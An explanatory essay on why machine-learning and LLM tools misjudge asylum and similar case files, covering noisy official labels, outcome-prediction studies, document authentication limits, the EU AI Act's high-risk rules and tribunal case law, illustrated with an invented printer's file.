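# Why machine-learning classifiers fail on sparse, unusual or falsified case files

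## Case files, credibility judgements and the software that scores them

A case file holds the forms, documents, interview records and notes that an office uses to decide about one person or one claim. Immigration authorities, insurers, lenders and employers run many such files through software before a person decides. Some of these programs are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a set of classes, such as "genuine" and "suspect", usually by computing a numerical score. Others use a large language model (LLM), which developers train to predict text and an office can then instruct to classify or summarise a file.

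Much of the difficulty in judging a case file is deciding what to believe. The claimant describes events that nobody in the office witnessed, and any supporting papers can be false, incomplete or absent. The problem is most acute in asylum cases, where the applicant's account is often most of the evidence. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there, on grounds such as religion or political opinion.

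### The printer's file

This example uses an invented applicant, a 34-year-old printer from a port city. On the day he applied, a clerk filled in a registration form with his trade, his route and one line of reasons, "arrested in April, one week, because of union". Eight months later an official interviewed him through an interpreter. In the 41-page transcript he describes printing leaflets for a banned dockworkers' union, his arrest on 14 March, nine days in a police station where officers beat the soles of his feet, and his release after an uncle paid someone. He left the country in June. At one point the interpreter corrects herself about the name of a month.

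The file also contains a photograph of an arrest warrant dated 3 May, which his sister sent to his phone. The photograph cuts off part of the stamp, and the surname differs by one letter from the one on the form. He says the original is in his mother's house. The file also has a letter from a doctor in the host country, who found scars on both his soles, considers them consistent with the beating he describes, and notes poor sleep and memory. The file has no passport and nothing from the union or the police station.

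The official has to decide whether this man printed the leaflets, whether the police held him for it, and whether a court really issued the warrant. This is the credibility assessment, in which the office judges whether to accept a person's account of past facts. ECRE's *New tool to support fair assessments of credibility in EU asylum systems*, a notice from an alliance of European refugee organisations, describes it as the step that determines which statements and evidence can enter the analysis of the applicant's fear. Mackey's *Assessment of Credibility under the EU Qualifications Directive*, a set of slides on judicial criteria, calls the result the claimant's "accepted profile".

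Risk assessment comes afterwards, when the official considers what would happen to the printer if he went home, given the facts she has accepted. The two judgements can have different outcomes. She may believe every word about the nine days in March and still refuse his claim, because the government that banned the union has since fallen. Or she may reject the warrant as a forgery, accept the leaflets and the arrest, and conclude that the police would arrest him again.

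Mackey's list of criteria includes internal consistency, external consistency, plausibility and sufficiency of detail. The printer's account has a problem with internal consistency because the form has April and one week where the transcript has 14 March and nine days. External consistency is whether his account matches other evidence, such as the doctor's letter or reports on whether police were raiding that union in March. Sufficiency of detail is whether he can describe the press, the paper and the cell as someone who had been there could. Plausibility is the loosest of the four. Whether an official believes that police would take money to release a man and then seek a warrant for him six weeks later depends heavily on what she thinks is normal in a country she may never have visited. Many decision-makers also count the late appearance of a serious claim against an applicant, and the beating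 is not on the form at all. But the form had only one line for reasons, and interpreters make mistakes, so officials are supposed to weigh these signs together rather than refuse a claim because of any one of them.

The standard of proof is how likely a fact must be before a decision-maker acts on it. Civil courts commonly require that a fact be more likely than not, a standard also called the balance of probabilities. Refugee law sets a lower standard for future harm. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the US Supreme Court accepted that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could make a fear well-founded, and British courts require a reasonable degree of likelihood. Countries differ on the standard for past facts. Britain long applied the same low standard to them, but in 2022 Parliament raised part of the test to the balance of probabilities. EU legislation does not specify a figure.

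In a commentary on AI in asylum decisions, Todesco and Bahr point to Article 4 of Directive 2011/95/EU, a directive since replaced by a 2024 regulation. Article 4 shares the burden of proof between applicant and authority. It also allows for the benefit of the doubt, so a claim can succeed without extensive documents if the applicant has, among other conditions, made a genuine effort, explained what is missing and given a coherent and plausible account. A program that counts every missing document against the applicant therefore applies a different rule from the one officials must follow.

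### From scanned page to decision

Someone has to turn the printer's file into data before software can score it. A clerk scans the pages, and optical character recognition converts the images into text. This works well on a typed form but less well on a phone photograph of a stamped warrant in another script, and a single misread digit can turn 3 May into 8 May. The text may then go through a translation program. A program that works only on the resulting text cannot recover what these steps lose or garble.

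An older kind of model reduces the file to features, which are numbers that describe it. Developers fit the model to past files, each with a label giving the answer they want it to reproduce, and later test its output against such labels. In asylum work the label is usually an official's decision, because nobody recorded what happened in the police station.

Suppose a developer uses logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, with the label "account rejected" and three features: *d*, the number of discrepancies between form and interview; *p*, which is 1 if there is a passport and 0 if not; and *m*, which is 1 if there is a medical letter. With invented weights, the model computes

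z = −0.2 + 0.8d − 0.9p − 0.6m

and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The printer has two discrepancies, no passport and a medical letter, so z is 0.8 and his score is 0.69. Had the clerk written "March" and "nine days" on the form, *d* would be 0, z would be −0.8 and the score 0.31. The man and the events are the same in both versions.

To use an LLM, the office writes a prompt, such as an instruction to list contradictions and rate the account from 0 to 100, and adds the transcript. No one picks features by hand. The model generates the rating as part of its text answer.

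A threshold then converts the score into an action. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags the printer's file, but it would not do so without the discrepancies. The caseworker who receives the file can call him back for another interview, ask for the original warrant, or decide without further checks. The score estimates how likely past officials would have been to reject such a file, not how likely it is that the police beat him, so a score above 0.5 does not mean that his account is probably false.

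Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a genuine item that the system flags as false, and a miss is a false item that it passes as genuine. Suppose an office runs 1,000 documents through a checker and later learns that 950 were genuine and 50 were false.

| Threshold | False, flagged | False, passed (misses) | Genuine, flagged (false alarms) | Genuine, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
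| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 931 |

Raising the threshold removes 76 false alarms and adds 15 misses. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, and the classifier has no information about that. A false alarm on an expense claim may take up an employee's afternoon, while one on the printer's warrant may contribute to his deportation. Accuracy is a poor guide too. At the lower threshold the checker is right on 89.5% of documents, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 95%. Of the 135 documents the checker flags at that threshold, 95 are genuine, so a reviewer who trusted every flag would be wrong about seven times in ten.

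### Four kinds of tool

Programs that bear on credibility do rather different jobs, and it helps to keep them apart, because they fail in different ways.

Outcome predictors use patterns in past decisions to estimate how an office or court will decide a whole case. The three-feature model above is a toy version. Researchers have built outcome predictors for refugee cases. Gudur's *Efficiency at What Cost?*, a paper from the Prague institute EUROPEUM, reviews the AI now used in EU asylum and border procedures. Its examples are forecasting, biometric checks, dialect recognition and case matching, and none is an outcome predictor. Outcome predictors for EU asylum cases therefore appear to remain in research, although lenders have long scored loan applicants in much the same way.

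Document checkers examine a single item, such as a passport, a payslip or the printer's warrant, for signs that someone forged or tampered with it. Border gates routinely verify the chips in passports, and banks check photographed identity papers when a customer opens an account. Such checks rely on knowing what a genuine document looks like, and a provincial arrest warrant is much less familiar than a passport.

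Consistency checkers compare statements with one another or with outside evidence. Two tools in current use come close to this. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses DIAS, which analyses an applicant's speech to indicate a country or region of origin. According to Gudur, the office has reportedly used it since 2017 for certain Arabic dialects and since 2022 for Dari, Farsi and Pashto. The analysis is done before the asylum interview, so the applicant may begin the interview with a result already against him, and critics object that language is an unreliable guide to nationality. The Dutch immigration service uses Casematcher to search past and current claims for similar accounts and rank them by relevance. Caseworkers must assess the results and make the decision themselves. For the printer, it might find other dockworkers who named the same police station, which would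 help him. Gudur reports a concern that when an unusual story has no match, the caseworker will take its strangeness for a sign of invention. Programs that judge the contradictions in a transcript line by line are still at the research stage, as far as the public record shows.

LLM summarisers shorten a file, and LLM annotators mark passages in it, such as dates, alleged persecutors and the documents that the applicant mentions. The British Home Office has piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Researchers use annotators to extract facts from large collections of decisions.

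Lie detectors fall outside this scheme because they assess the person's body, not the case file. The best-known, AVATAR, records gaze, posture and voice during an interview and checks for departures from the person's baseline. Gudur cites several experiments that reported accuracy of 85% or more, but none took place in a real asylum procedure, and the system is not in public operation.

Published accounts of AI use in asylum systems are incomplete, so a tool's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody uses it. Dumbrava's 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence in asylum procedures in the EU*, lists dialect recognition, name transliteration, automatic transcription and case matching among the applications in Member States, and says deployment is at an early stage overall. *Digital Transformation of Asylum and Reception Systems* (2025), an update from the EU's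 asylum agency, likewise found most countries at an early stage or not using AI at all, but it drew on a query about reception (housing, allowances, information) that not every country answered. In *Use of artificial intelligence in asylum and immigration procedures*, the EU's fundamental rights agency describes the use of AI in asylum and immigration decisions as increasing, and it is still researching how officials work with it.

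### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Annex III* lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk. Point 7(c) covers systems that help public authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and associated complaints, with regard to eligibility, "including related assessments of the reliability of evidence". An outcome predictor for asylum claims would almost certainly be covered.

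In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission tries to draw finer distinctions for the other kinds of tool. It writes that systems that assess the reliability of evidence should in principle count as high-risk because they generally influence the decision. Article 6(3) of the Act nevertheless exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and a program that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements can qualify. Such a program may therefore show "April" beside "14 March" in the printer's file, but it loses the exemption if it labels the difference a credibility concern.

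Neutral summaries can also be exempt, provided that the system adds nothing the applicant did not say and makes no credibility assessment. This distinction looks hard to maintain in practice, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the tool, while every summary it produces has to be neutral. A ten-line summary of the printer's interview might keep both dates but omit the interpreter's correction. It would contain no opinion about him, yet it could still determine how the official reads the other 40 pages. The Commission does not let a vendor claim the exemption for a harmless module inside a single assistant that steers the eligibility analysis.

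The Act's exception in Annex III for "the verification of travel documents" applies only to point 7(d), on systems that detect, recognise or identify people, and not to point 7(c), though readers sometimes take it to exempt document checks altogether. In the Commission's examples, a check for morphed photographs, wrong inks or copied signatures falls outside 7(d) as document verification but is high-risk under 7(c) when it forms a step in examining eligibility. The printer's warrant is not a travel document, so the exception would not cover it anyway. Point 5(b) makes scoring people's creditworthiness high-risk but leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's detector of forged payslips could be exempt from duties that would apply to a similar detector in an asylum office.

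The guidelines are a draft. The European Commission notes in the companion volume, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to errors and to outsiders who try to manipulate its inputs or training data. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other available evidence. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines*,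 putting a person at the end of the process does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, and it remains unclear how accurate a system must be for a rare kind of claim.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in migration. Modulos, a vendor of compliance software, explains that a high-risk system already in service on that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An asylum office that installs a credibility tool in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore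 use it for nearly three years before Articles 14 and 15 apply to it.

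## What a classifier learns from past decisions

The labels on old asylum files are officials' decisions, and an office rarely checks afterwards whether the account was true. Suppose one official accepted the printer's account and another rejected a dockworker's almost identical one. Both files enter the training data, labelled with those decisions. A model that matched every label would also accept the printer and reject the dockworker. Because accuracy is usually measured as agreement with the labels, the model would score 100% even though it repeated every mistake the office had made.

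LLMs avoid only part of this problem. An office can give an LLM instructions without training it on past decisions, but anyone checking its performance has to compare its ratings with something, usually those same decisions.

### Predicting outcomes from court records

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used records of 492,903 US asylum hearings before 441 judges from 1981 to 2013. They had 137 features for each hearing, including the applicant's nationality and family size, the hour the hearing began, the judge's sex and law school, the volume of news about refugees, and the weather. They also computed "trend features", such as the judge's average grant rate and the outcomes of the judge's previous five cases. No feature recorded what the applicant said or whether the judge believed it.

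Chen and Eagel used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree is built from a different random sample of past cases and sorts cases by a series of tests on their features. Chen and Eagel trained the forest on all hearings up to the end of one year and predicted the outcomes of the next year's hearings, doing this for each of 27 years.

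By 2013 the random forest predicted about 82% of outcomes correctly. Over the whole period, though, the reported counts give an accuracy of 78%, and always predicting "deny" would have been right about 75% of the time. When the forest predicted a grant, the judge granted asylum in only 55% of cases. Some features also included information that was unavailable at the time, because a judge's average grant rate included later decisions. Without these features, accuracy averaged 79% across the years, so the later decisions seem to have contributed little.

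A random forest also gives each feature a weight, which measures roughly how much the trees used it. Trend features had 49% of the weight, facts about the case 20% and the judge's personal characteristics 10%. Chen and Eagel conclude that trends and the judge's characteristics, which "may seem unfair", drive most of the outcome. "Unfair" is too strong for at least part of the 49%, because 14 points belong to the average grant rate for the applicant's nationality, and some countries are more dangerous than others. The judge's own average grant rate, which has 18 points, is harder to defend.

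For *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (2022), Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues used about 8,000 published summaries of Danish appeal decisions from 2003 to 2020, all involving people the immigration service had already refused asylum. They extracted 13 features, including nationality, religion, year of entry and any mention of discrepancies in the case, and trained six kinds of classifier on every combination of these features. Because most appeals fail, they also drew a balanced sample with equal numbers of successes and failures, in which guessing is right half the time.

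The results on the balanced sample depended heavily on the method. Support vector machines, which look for a boundary between the two classes, scored between 42% and 61%. Single decision trees scored between 44% and 78%, and the best random forest reached 82%. A researcher who had tried only support vector machines might have concluded that Danish appeals were close to unpredictable. Reporting only the best forest would have made them look predictable, but its score was partly due to luck because it was the highest among several thousand models.

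Decisions can be predictable without being biased. Katsikouli and colleagues point out that religion and nationality are among the grounds on which the Refugee Convention protects people. If a board rightly accepted most applicants from a country at war, its decisions would also be predictable from nationality.

Nearly 40% of the summaries mentioned discrepancies, which bear on credibility, yet the board overturned refusals almost as often in those cases as in the others. Someone wrote the summaries after the board had decided and included only the discrepancies they thought worth mentioning, so the similar rates do not show that discrepancies hardly matter.

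Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) claim in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* that politics and the choice of judge affect the outcome more than the merits of the case. They analysed 5,975,440 US immigration court proceedings and treated cases as similar if they shared a nationality, a court and a five-year period. For each decision they computed a partisanship score, the proportion of similar cases from a different political climate (another party in the White House, or a different majority in the state's last presidential vote) that ended the opposite way. A second score, cohort consistency, measures how often a judge's decisions match those of other judges in similar cases. With these two scores, their best model predicted 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 87% for always predicting denial, and explained 58.54% of the variability.

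The 58.54% does not support the claim, because Raman and colleagues computed both scores from the same decisions they then predicted. They acknowledge this leakage but understate its effect. If politics had no influence and judges granted 10% of a group's claims under every president, any grant would get a partisanship score of 0.9, because 90% of the comparison cases ended in denial, and any denial would get 0.1. The decision could then be worked out from the score, even though politics played no part in it. The court data also contained nothing about the merits of the claims, so the study could not account for them.

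The accuracy figures from all three studies are out of date, because their newest cases date from 2021 and US courts have changed a great deal since. Judges granted asylum to 38.2% of applicants in August 2024 and 19.2% in August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half While Wide Disparities Found* (2025), a release from a research centre that collects US government records. A program that always predicted denial would have been right about 62% of the time in the first month and 81% in the second, without any change to the program.

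### How far officials differ

Differences between the officials whose decisions serve as labels give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. US immigration judges, for example, generally receive their cases at random within a court, so over many cases they see the same mix of applicants. If one judge grants 20% of claims and another in the same court grants 60%, at least 40% of applicants would get a different answer if they changed judges. If every case has one right answer, one of the two judges is wrong each time they differ, so their error rates must add up to at least 40%, an average of at least 20% each. Which judge makes more of the errors can't be determined from the grant rates.

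Canadian figures show much wider gaps. In *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates*, Rehaag (2025) compared members of the Immigration and Refugee Board, who decide refugee claims. Among members with more than 30 decisions in 2024, 25 accepted every claimant and one accepted 3.3%. Rehaag also predicted each member's acceptance rate from the average rates for their claimants' countries of origin. The prediction was 70.3% for the member who accepted 3.3%, and 82.8% for another who accepted 24.5%.

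The calculation for the two US judges does not apply to Canada, because board members do not all receive the same mix of cases. Some specialise in particular kinds of claim, and the board accepts some claims on paper without a hearing, which raises the acceptance rates of the members who handle them. Country of origin is also a crude measure of a claim's strength. Still, differences in cases could explain a gap of 67 points only if one member's claims were extraordinarily weak compared with others from the same countries. A model trained on that member's decisions would learn to refuse almost everyone.

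### The British check of 47 grants

Rereading the files is a more direct way to test the labels. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that a Home Office team sampled 47 of 348 asylum grants in August and September 2025 and found that 37 of them contained too little evidence for a decision. The report calls those 37 grants likely to be incorrect.

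The Home Office's routine checks gave very different results. In the year to October 2025, checkers sampled about 3,000 decisions in the main adult units and rated 54% satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and only 6% unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome. The choice of files may explain part of the difference. Routine sampling covers refusals as well as grants, and Tuckett does not explain how the Home Office chose the 348 files, which may already have looked doubtful. He calls the check of those files "only one limited exercise".

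A refugee's file can contain too little evidence to support the claim because the official failed to ask the questions that would have brought it out. If that file is labelled "accept", the label is correct but the file is a poor training example. A model that learns from it will associate acceptance with whatever happens to be in the file, such as a nationality or a turn of phrase.

Even the routine scores are uncertain. Tuckett's inspectors calculated the 54%, but the Home Office's own analysis gave 62% for the same period, and the two figures could not be reconciled. Errors are unsurprising given the conditions in which officials worked. The Home Office expected them to complete most interviews in about two hours, and inspectors found files in which the interviewer had asked the applicant to keep answers short and had left important facts unexplored. From April 2024 to May 2025, decision-makers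 left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months, so people new to the work must have made many of the decisions. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot improperly in interviews and decision letters, so a future model trained on those files would learn partly from the output of other models.

### Errors that nobody corrects

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so it cannot tell how many of the people it turned down would have repaid. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the name "selective labels problem" to cases like this, where the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Their main example was bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. An analyst cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones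 with similar records, because the judge may have seen something in court that the data do not contain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that works where courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their later conduct is on record. The analyst lets the algorithm choose which of these released defendants to jail, until its jailing rate matches the strict judge's. The analyst then compares the proportion of the remaining defendants who fail to appear with the strict judge's record.

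Asylum offices cannot use this remedy, because a lenient official's files contain little more evidence of whether claims were true than a strict official's. If the office refuses the printer and sends him home, the police may arrest him again, but nobody will record the arrest in the office's database. If it accepts him, he finds work and stays, and the office would discover only by chance that he had invented his story.

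Appeals correct some of the labels. Rehaag found that claimants in Canada won 30.6% of the appeals that the board's appeal division decided on the merits in 2024. Some won because of new evidence, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the file at the time. Claimants' success rate also depended on the appeal member, ranging from 4.8% to 69.1% among members with at least 30 decisions. A corrected label is therefore a second official's opinion, which is probably better informed than the first but is still not a record of what happened.

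Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people, 60 of them appeal, and the tribunal reverses 40 of the refusals. A careful developer corrects those 40 labels, but the remaining 60 wrong refusals stay in the data, and the training process treats them as correct. They are unlikely to be a random selection. People without a lawyer may be less likely to appeal, and some people have no right to. In Canada, Rehaag notes, those with no right to appeal include claimants who came through the United States under an exception to the two countries' agreement on asylum claims. Wrong grants are rarely corrected this way, since a successful applicant has no reason to appeal.

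In Britain, the Home Office could not send appeal outcomes, including reversals, back to its decision-making units after it moved to a new casework system, according to Tuckett, although some units found local workarounds. A separate team reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% had been incorrect or partly flawed. A developer who took labels from the original decisions would train the model to treat all the withdrawn cases as refusals.

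### From agreement to true accuracy

Suppose a model agrees with officials on 90 of 100 test cases, and the officials are right on 80. Each case can only be accepted or rejected, so in each of the 10 cases where the model and the official disagree, one of them must be right. The model's true accuracy therefore depends on how many of those 10 cases the official got wrong.

| Disagreements where the official was right | Disagreements where the official was wrong | Cases the model gets right |
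|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 8 | 2 | 74 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 |

The model's true accuracy can be anything from 70% to 90%. If its disagreements were unrelated to whether the official was right, 8 of the 10 would fall on correct decisions and its accuracy would be 74%, below the officials' 80%. In general, when officials are right with frequency *p* and the model disagrees with them with frequency *d*, its accuracy lies between *p* − *d* and *p* + *d*, as long as *d* is no larger than *p* or 1 − *p*. A model that agrees with officials more often can be less accurate. One that agreed on all 100 cases would be right on exactly 80, ten fewer than in the best case in the table. An office cannot tell which row of the table applies to its model, because it does not know which 20 decisions were wrong, and in practice the 80% figure would also be a guess.

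What a classifier learns depends heavily on the kind of mistakes officials make. Suppose 100 dockworkers give true and nearly identical accounts, and hurried officials reject 20 of them for no consistent reason. The best prediction for every such file is "accept", which would match the officials' decisions in only 80 cases but be correct in all 100. Training on many decisions can average out random errors in this way, which is a good argument for learning from imperfect labels.

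Training on more files does not correct errors that officials share. If officials regularly reject people whose dates differ between the form and the interview, because they think honest people remember dates, then the discrepancy reliably predicts rejection. The model will give it a large weight, like the 0.8 in the three-feature model, and the printer's score will rise. Adding more files from the same office would only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

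### Using prediction to examine the officials

Supporters of outcome prediction reply that a model of past decisions can show how officials behave, whether or not their decisions were right. If including the judge's name improves predictions for otherwise comparable cases, the judge is affecting outcomes that should depend on the claim. Raman and colleagues suggest that the US Justice Department use such comparisons to find judges who differ sharply from their peers and to direct training and supervision. Katsikouli and colleagues see a similar use for courts that want to detect bias in their own practice.

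An analyst can do this kind of audit without knowing which applicants told the truth, but needs the decision-maker's identity, which the Danish summaries lack, and some assurance that the officials being compared received similar cases. Random assignment provides the best assurance. Without it, the analyst needs detailed information about the claims, beyond nationalities and hearing times. For example, Chen and Eagel found higher grant rates just before lunch and at the end of the day, but if courts tend to schedule certain kinds of case at those hours, that could explain the pattern.

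An unusual judge may still be a good one. In the data that Raman and colleagues used, denial was the normal outcome, so judges with high consistency scores tended to grant little asylum. Women scored lower on average than men, 0.77 against 0.80. Raman and colleagues link this to earlier findings that women grant asylum more often. A court where every judge refused every applicant would have a perfect score of 1. Supervisors who pressed outliers to decide like their colleagues would make a court more consistent, but might also make it wrong more often.

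The audit also does not support scoring new applicants. It looks for patterns across judges in thousands of closed cases. A court can act on the result by clarifying its guidance, reviewing a sample of a judge's files or changing how it assigns cases, all without giving the printer a credibility score.

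## Why a document's truth cannot be read from the document itself

Documents might seem to offer firmer ground than officials' opinions, since a court either issued a warrant against the printer or did not. But the asylum office does not have the court's records. It has a photograph of a piece of paper, and four separate questions to answer about that paper:

- **Issuer:** did the court named on the warrant make it?
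- **Alteration:** has anyone changed it since?
- **Person:** does it concern this applicant?
- **Truth:** is what it says true?

A document can be genuine in some respects and false in others. A forged document comes from someone other than its stated issuer. An altered document is a genuine one that somebody changed after it was issued. An improperly issued document comes from the real issuer, but someone obtained it by bribery or deceit, so it can have the correct paper and seal but false contents.

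### The photographed warrant

The photograph of the printer's warrant can at most help show who issued the warrant and whether it was altered. Software can compare the layout, typeface and stamp with those of known warrants from the same court, if it has any, and look for signs that someone edited the image around the date. This evidence is weak because the photograph cuts off part of the stamp and shows little of the paper.

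Nobody can tell from the photograph alone whether the warrant concerns him. The surname on the warrant differs by one letter from the one on his form. A court clerk may have misspelt it, a translator may have transliterated it differently, or the court may want a different man. A sharper photograph would not settle this, but an identity card with a number that also appears on the warrant would help.

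The truth of an arrest warrant is hard to judge because the warrant implies that a court wants someone arrested and also states what he is supposed to have done. Suppose a printer seeking asylum submits a warrant accusing him of theft. His claim depends more on whether the court wants him than on whether he is guilty. If the police invented the theft to punish him for printing leaflets, the accusation is false, but the warrant is strong evidence of persecution. If his uncle paid a clerk to type the warrant, nobody is looking for him, yet the document could look identical.

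Britain's leading ruling on such documents is the Immigration Appeal Tribunal's *Ahmed (Tanveer) (Documents Unreliable and forged)* (2002), usually known as *Tanveer Ahmed*. At the hearing, the Home Office's representative pointed out that a genuine document can contain true or false information, and so can a false one. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 warrants.

| | The court wants the applicant | The court does not want him |
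|---|---|---|
| The court's office produced the warrant | 45 | 15 |
| Someone else produced it | 15 | 25 |

A perfect forgery detector would pass 60 of these warrants and flag 40. An official who treated every pass as proof that the applicant was wanted, and every flag as proof that he was not, would be wrong in 30 cases, even though the detector made no mistakes.

People with true claims sometimes submit false papers, often because they cannot get real ones. The applicant in *Tanveer Ahmed* belonged to a Pakistani political party, the MQM, and said the police suspected him of murder. The adjudicator who first heard his case rejected the arrest warrant and the police report but accepted that the police had arrested him twice. The claim failed mainly because his quick releases suggested that the authorities had no serious interest in him.

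### What a passport chip can prove

An electronic passport answers the questions of issuer and alteration with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check works like this:

1. The issuing state stores the holder's name, birth date, passport number and photograph on the chip in separate groups of data.
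2. Its computer puts each group through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the name produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that give the same one.
3. The passport authority signs the list of strings with its secret key. It stores the list and the signature on the chip, along with a certificate that contains its public key.
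4. A central authority in the same state has already signed that certificate. Other states obtain the central authority's public key in advance, through diplomatic exchange or through the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO.
5. At the border, the reader uses the central authority's public key to check the certificate, and the key in the certificate to check the signature on the list. It then recomputes the strings from the data on the chip and compares them with the list.

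If every step succeeds, the state made these data and nobody has changed them. A forger who altered the surname would need a new signature, which he could not make without the secret key. But he could copy all the signed data unchanged to another chip. Many passports guard against this with a second secret key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random challenge that only a chip with that key can answer. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, describes a remaining weakness, the relay attack, in which an attacker forwards the reader's messages to a genuine chip somewhere else.

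Someone still has to compare the photograph on the chip with the traveller's face to check that the passport is his. The signature also does not show that the recorded facts are true, because the passport office may have taken the name and birth date from a birth certificate that the family bought. One corrupt official can produce any number of passports that pass every check. Das and colleagues describe failures at the issuing stage as rare but potentially systemic.

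### Papers without a signature

Warrants, birth certificates, party cards, clinic letters and employers' letters rarely have anything comparable to the signing scheme used for passports. That scheme works because well over a hundred states follow one technical standard and each has a central key. There are far more courts, clinics and party branches than states, most of them have no signing key, and an asylum office has no trusted list for looking up the keys that do exist.

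An examiner therefore has to compare the document with a reference specimen, a known genuine example from the same issuer and period. EU governments publish descriptions of passports and identity cards in a shared register called PRADO. But a warrant from a provincial court in a given year may have no specimen outside the country where it was issued.

Comparing a document with a specimen can also mislead, because local practice varies. Courts run out of printed forms, replace worn stamps and employ clerks who spell names as they hear them, so a genuine warrant can look wrong. A forger who copies a good specimen may produce a neater document than the court does.

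The same irregularity can count for or against a document's authenticity. In *AR* (2017), a case about a gay man from Pakistan, Scotland's civil appeal court noticed that his official documents disagreed on details, and asked why a forger would have left such inconsistencies in. A program that only counted discrepancies would have treated them as evidence against him.

The official could ask the court whether it issued the printer's warrant. But many registries exist only on paper, refuse foreign enquiries or have lost records in a war. Where a registry answers, the enquiry may be dangerous because it could reveal to the government that the printer has applied for asylum and that someone at home, perhaps his sister, has photographed the warrant. EU law forbids asylum authorities to seek information from an alleged persecutor in a way that reveals the application. The reply might also be worthless,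 since a government that denies persecuting trade unionists has a reason to deny issuing the warrant.

In *Tanveer Ahmed*, the Immigration Appeal Tribunal observed that in certain countries people can buy birth, death and marriage certificates with false contents from the proper office, on the proper paper with the proper seals. An examiner will find nothing physically wrong with such a certificate. Checking the register offers little protection, because a clerk who sells a certificate can also enter it there.

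People also obtain false papers for reasons other than deceiving an asylum office. In *Davila-Puga*, an earlier case that the tribunal discussed, the applicant had used a fraudulent certificate to keep his job. It stated that he did not belong to a particular organisation. He later showed it to a British immigration officer, then based his asylum claim partly on his links with that organisation. The judge understood his original motive but still regarded the certificate as damaging to his credibility.

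### What copying removes

How much an examiner can learn from a document depends on whether they receive the original, a scan or a phone photo. Das and colleagues compare ways of inspecting identity documents, and much of their comparison applies to other documents. An examiner with the original can feel raised print, look for inks that glow under ultraviolet light and test the materials. A flatbed scan at 300 to 1,200 dots per inch makes those checks impossible but preserves microprinting and fine security patterns. A phone camera adds blur, distorted perspective and uneven light, then automatically compresses the image.

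Copying can also leave useful traces. A photograph of a screen often has moiré, a pattern of wavy interference, which suggests that the image was not taken directly from the paper. The moiré does not show why someone photographed a screen. The printer's sister, for example, might have had only a picture of the document on her phone.

JPEG, the usual compression format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amounts, especially of the fine ones. If someone edits the date in a JPEG image, the edited patch may have different rounding errors from the rest of the page, and some forensic programs look for that difference. A messaging app can erase the difference by shrinking and recompressing the whole picture. If the warrant ever contained such evidence, it may have lost it when the printer's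 sister sent it to him.

### How tribunals weigh documents

In *Tanveer Ahmed*, the Immigration Appeal Tribunal said a decision-maker should ask whether she can rely on a document after considering all the evidence together. It called merely asking whether the document is forged "a dangerous oversimplification". The applicant must show that the document is reliable. If the Home Office alleges forgery, it must prove the allegation on the balance of probabilities, but failing to do so does not make the document reliable. The tribunal thought such allegations would rarely be necessary.

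A document can therefore be a proven forgery, reliable, or neither. The printer's photographed warrant is currently neither. A checker that can only return "genuine" or "suspect" has no label for this third case. The checker also examines the warrant in isolation, which the tribunal said a decision-maker should not do.

The order in which an official considers the evidence also matters. In *Mibanga* (2005), an adjudicator disbelieved a Congolese applicant before turning to the medical and country reports that supported him. The Court of Appeal held that she should have considered all the evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Scottish judges in *AR* similarly criticised a tribunal for rejecting documents because it already doubted the man's account. But they accepted that an account can be so clearly false that a judge has to reject papers that look authentic. In the printer's case, a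 poor score for the warrant should count for less if the doctor's letter and reports of police raids support his account of the arrest.

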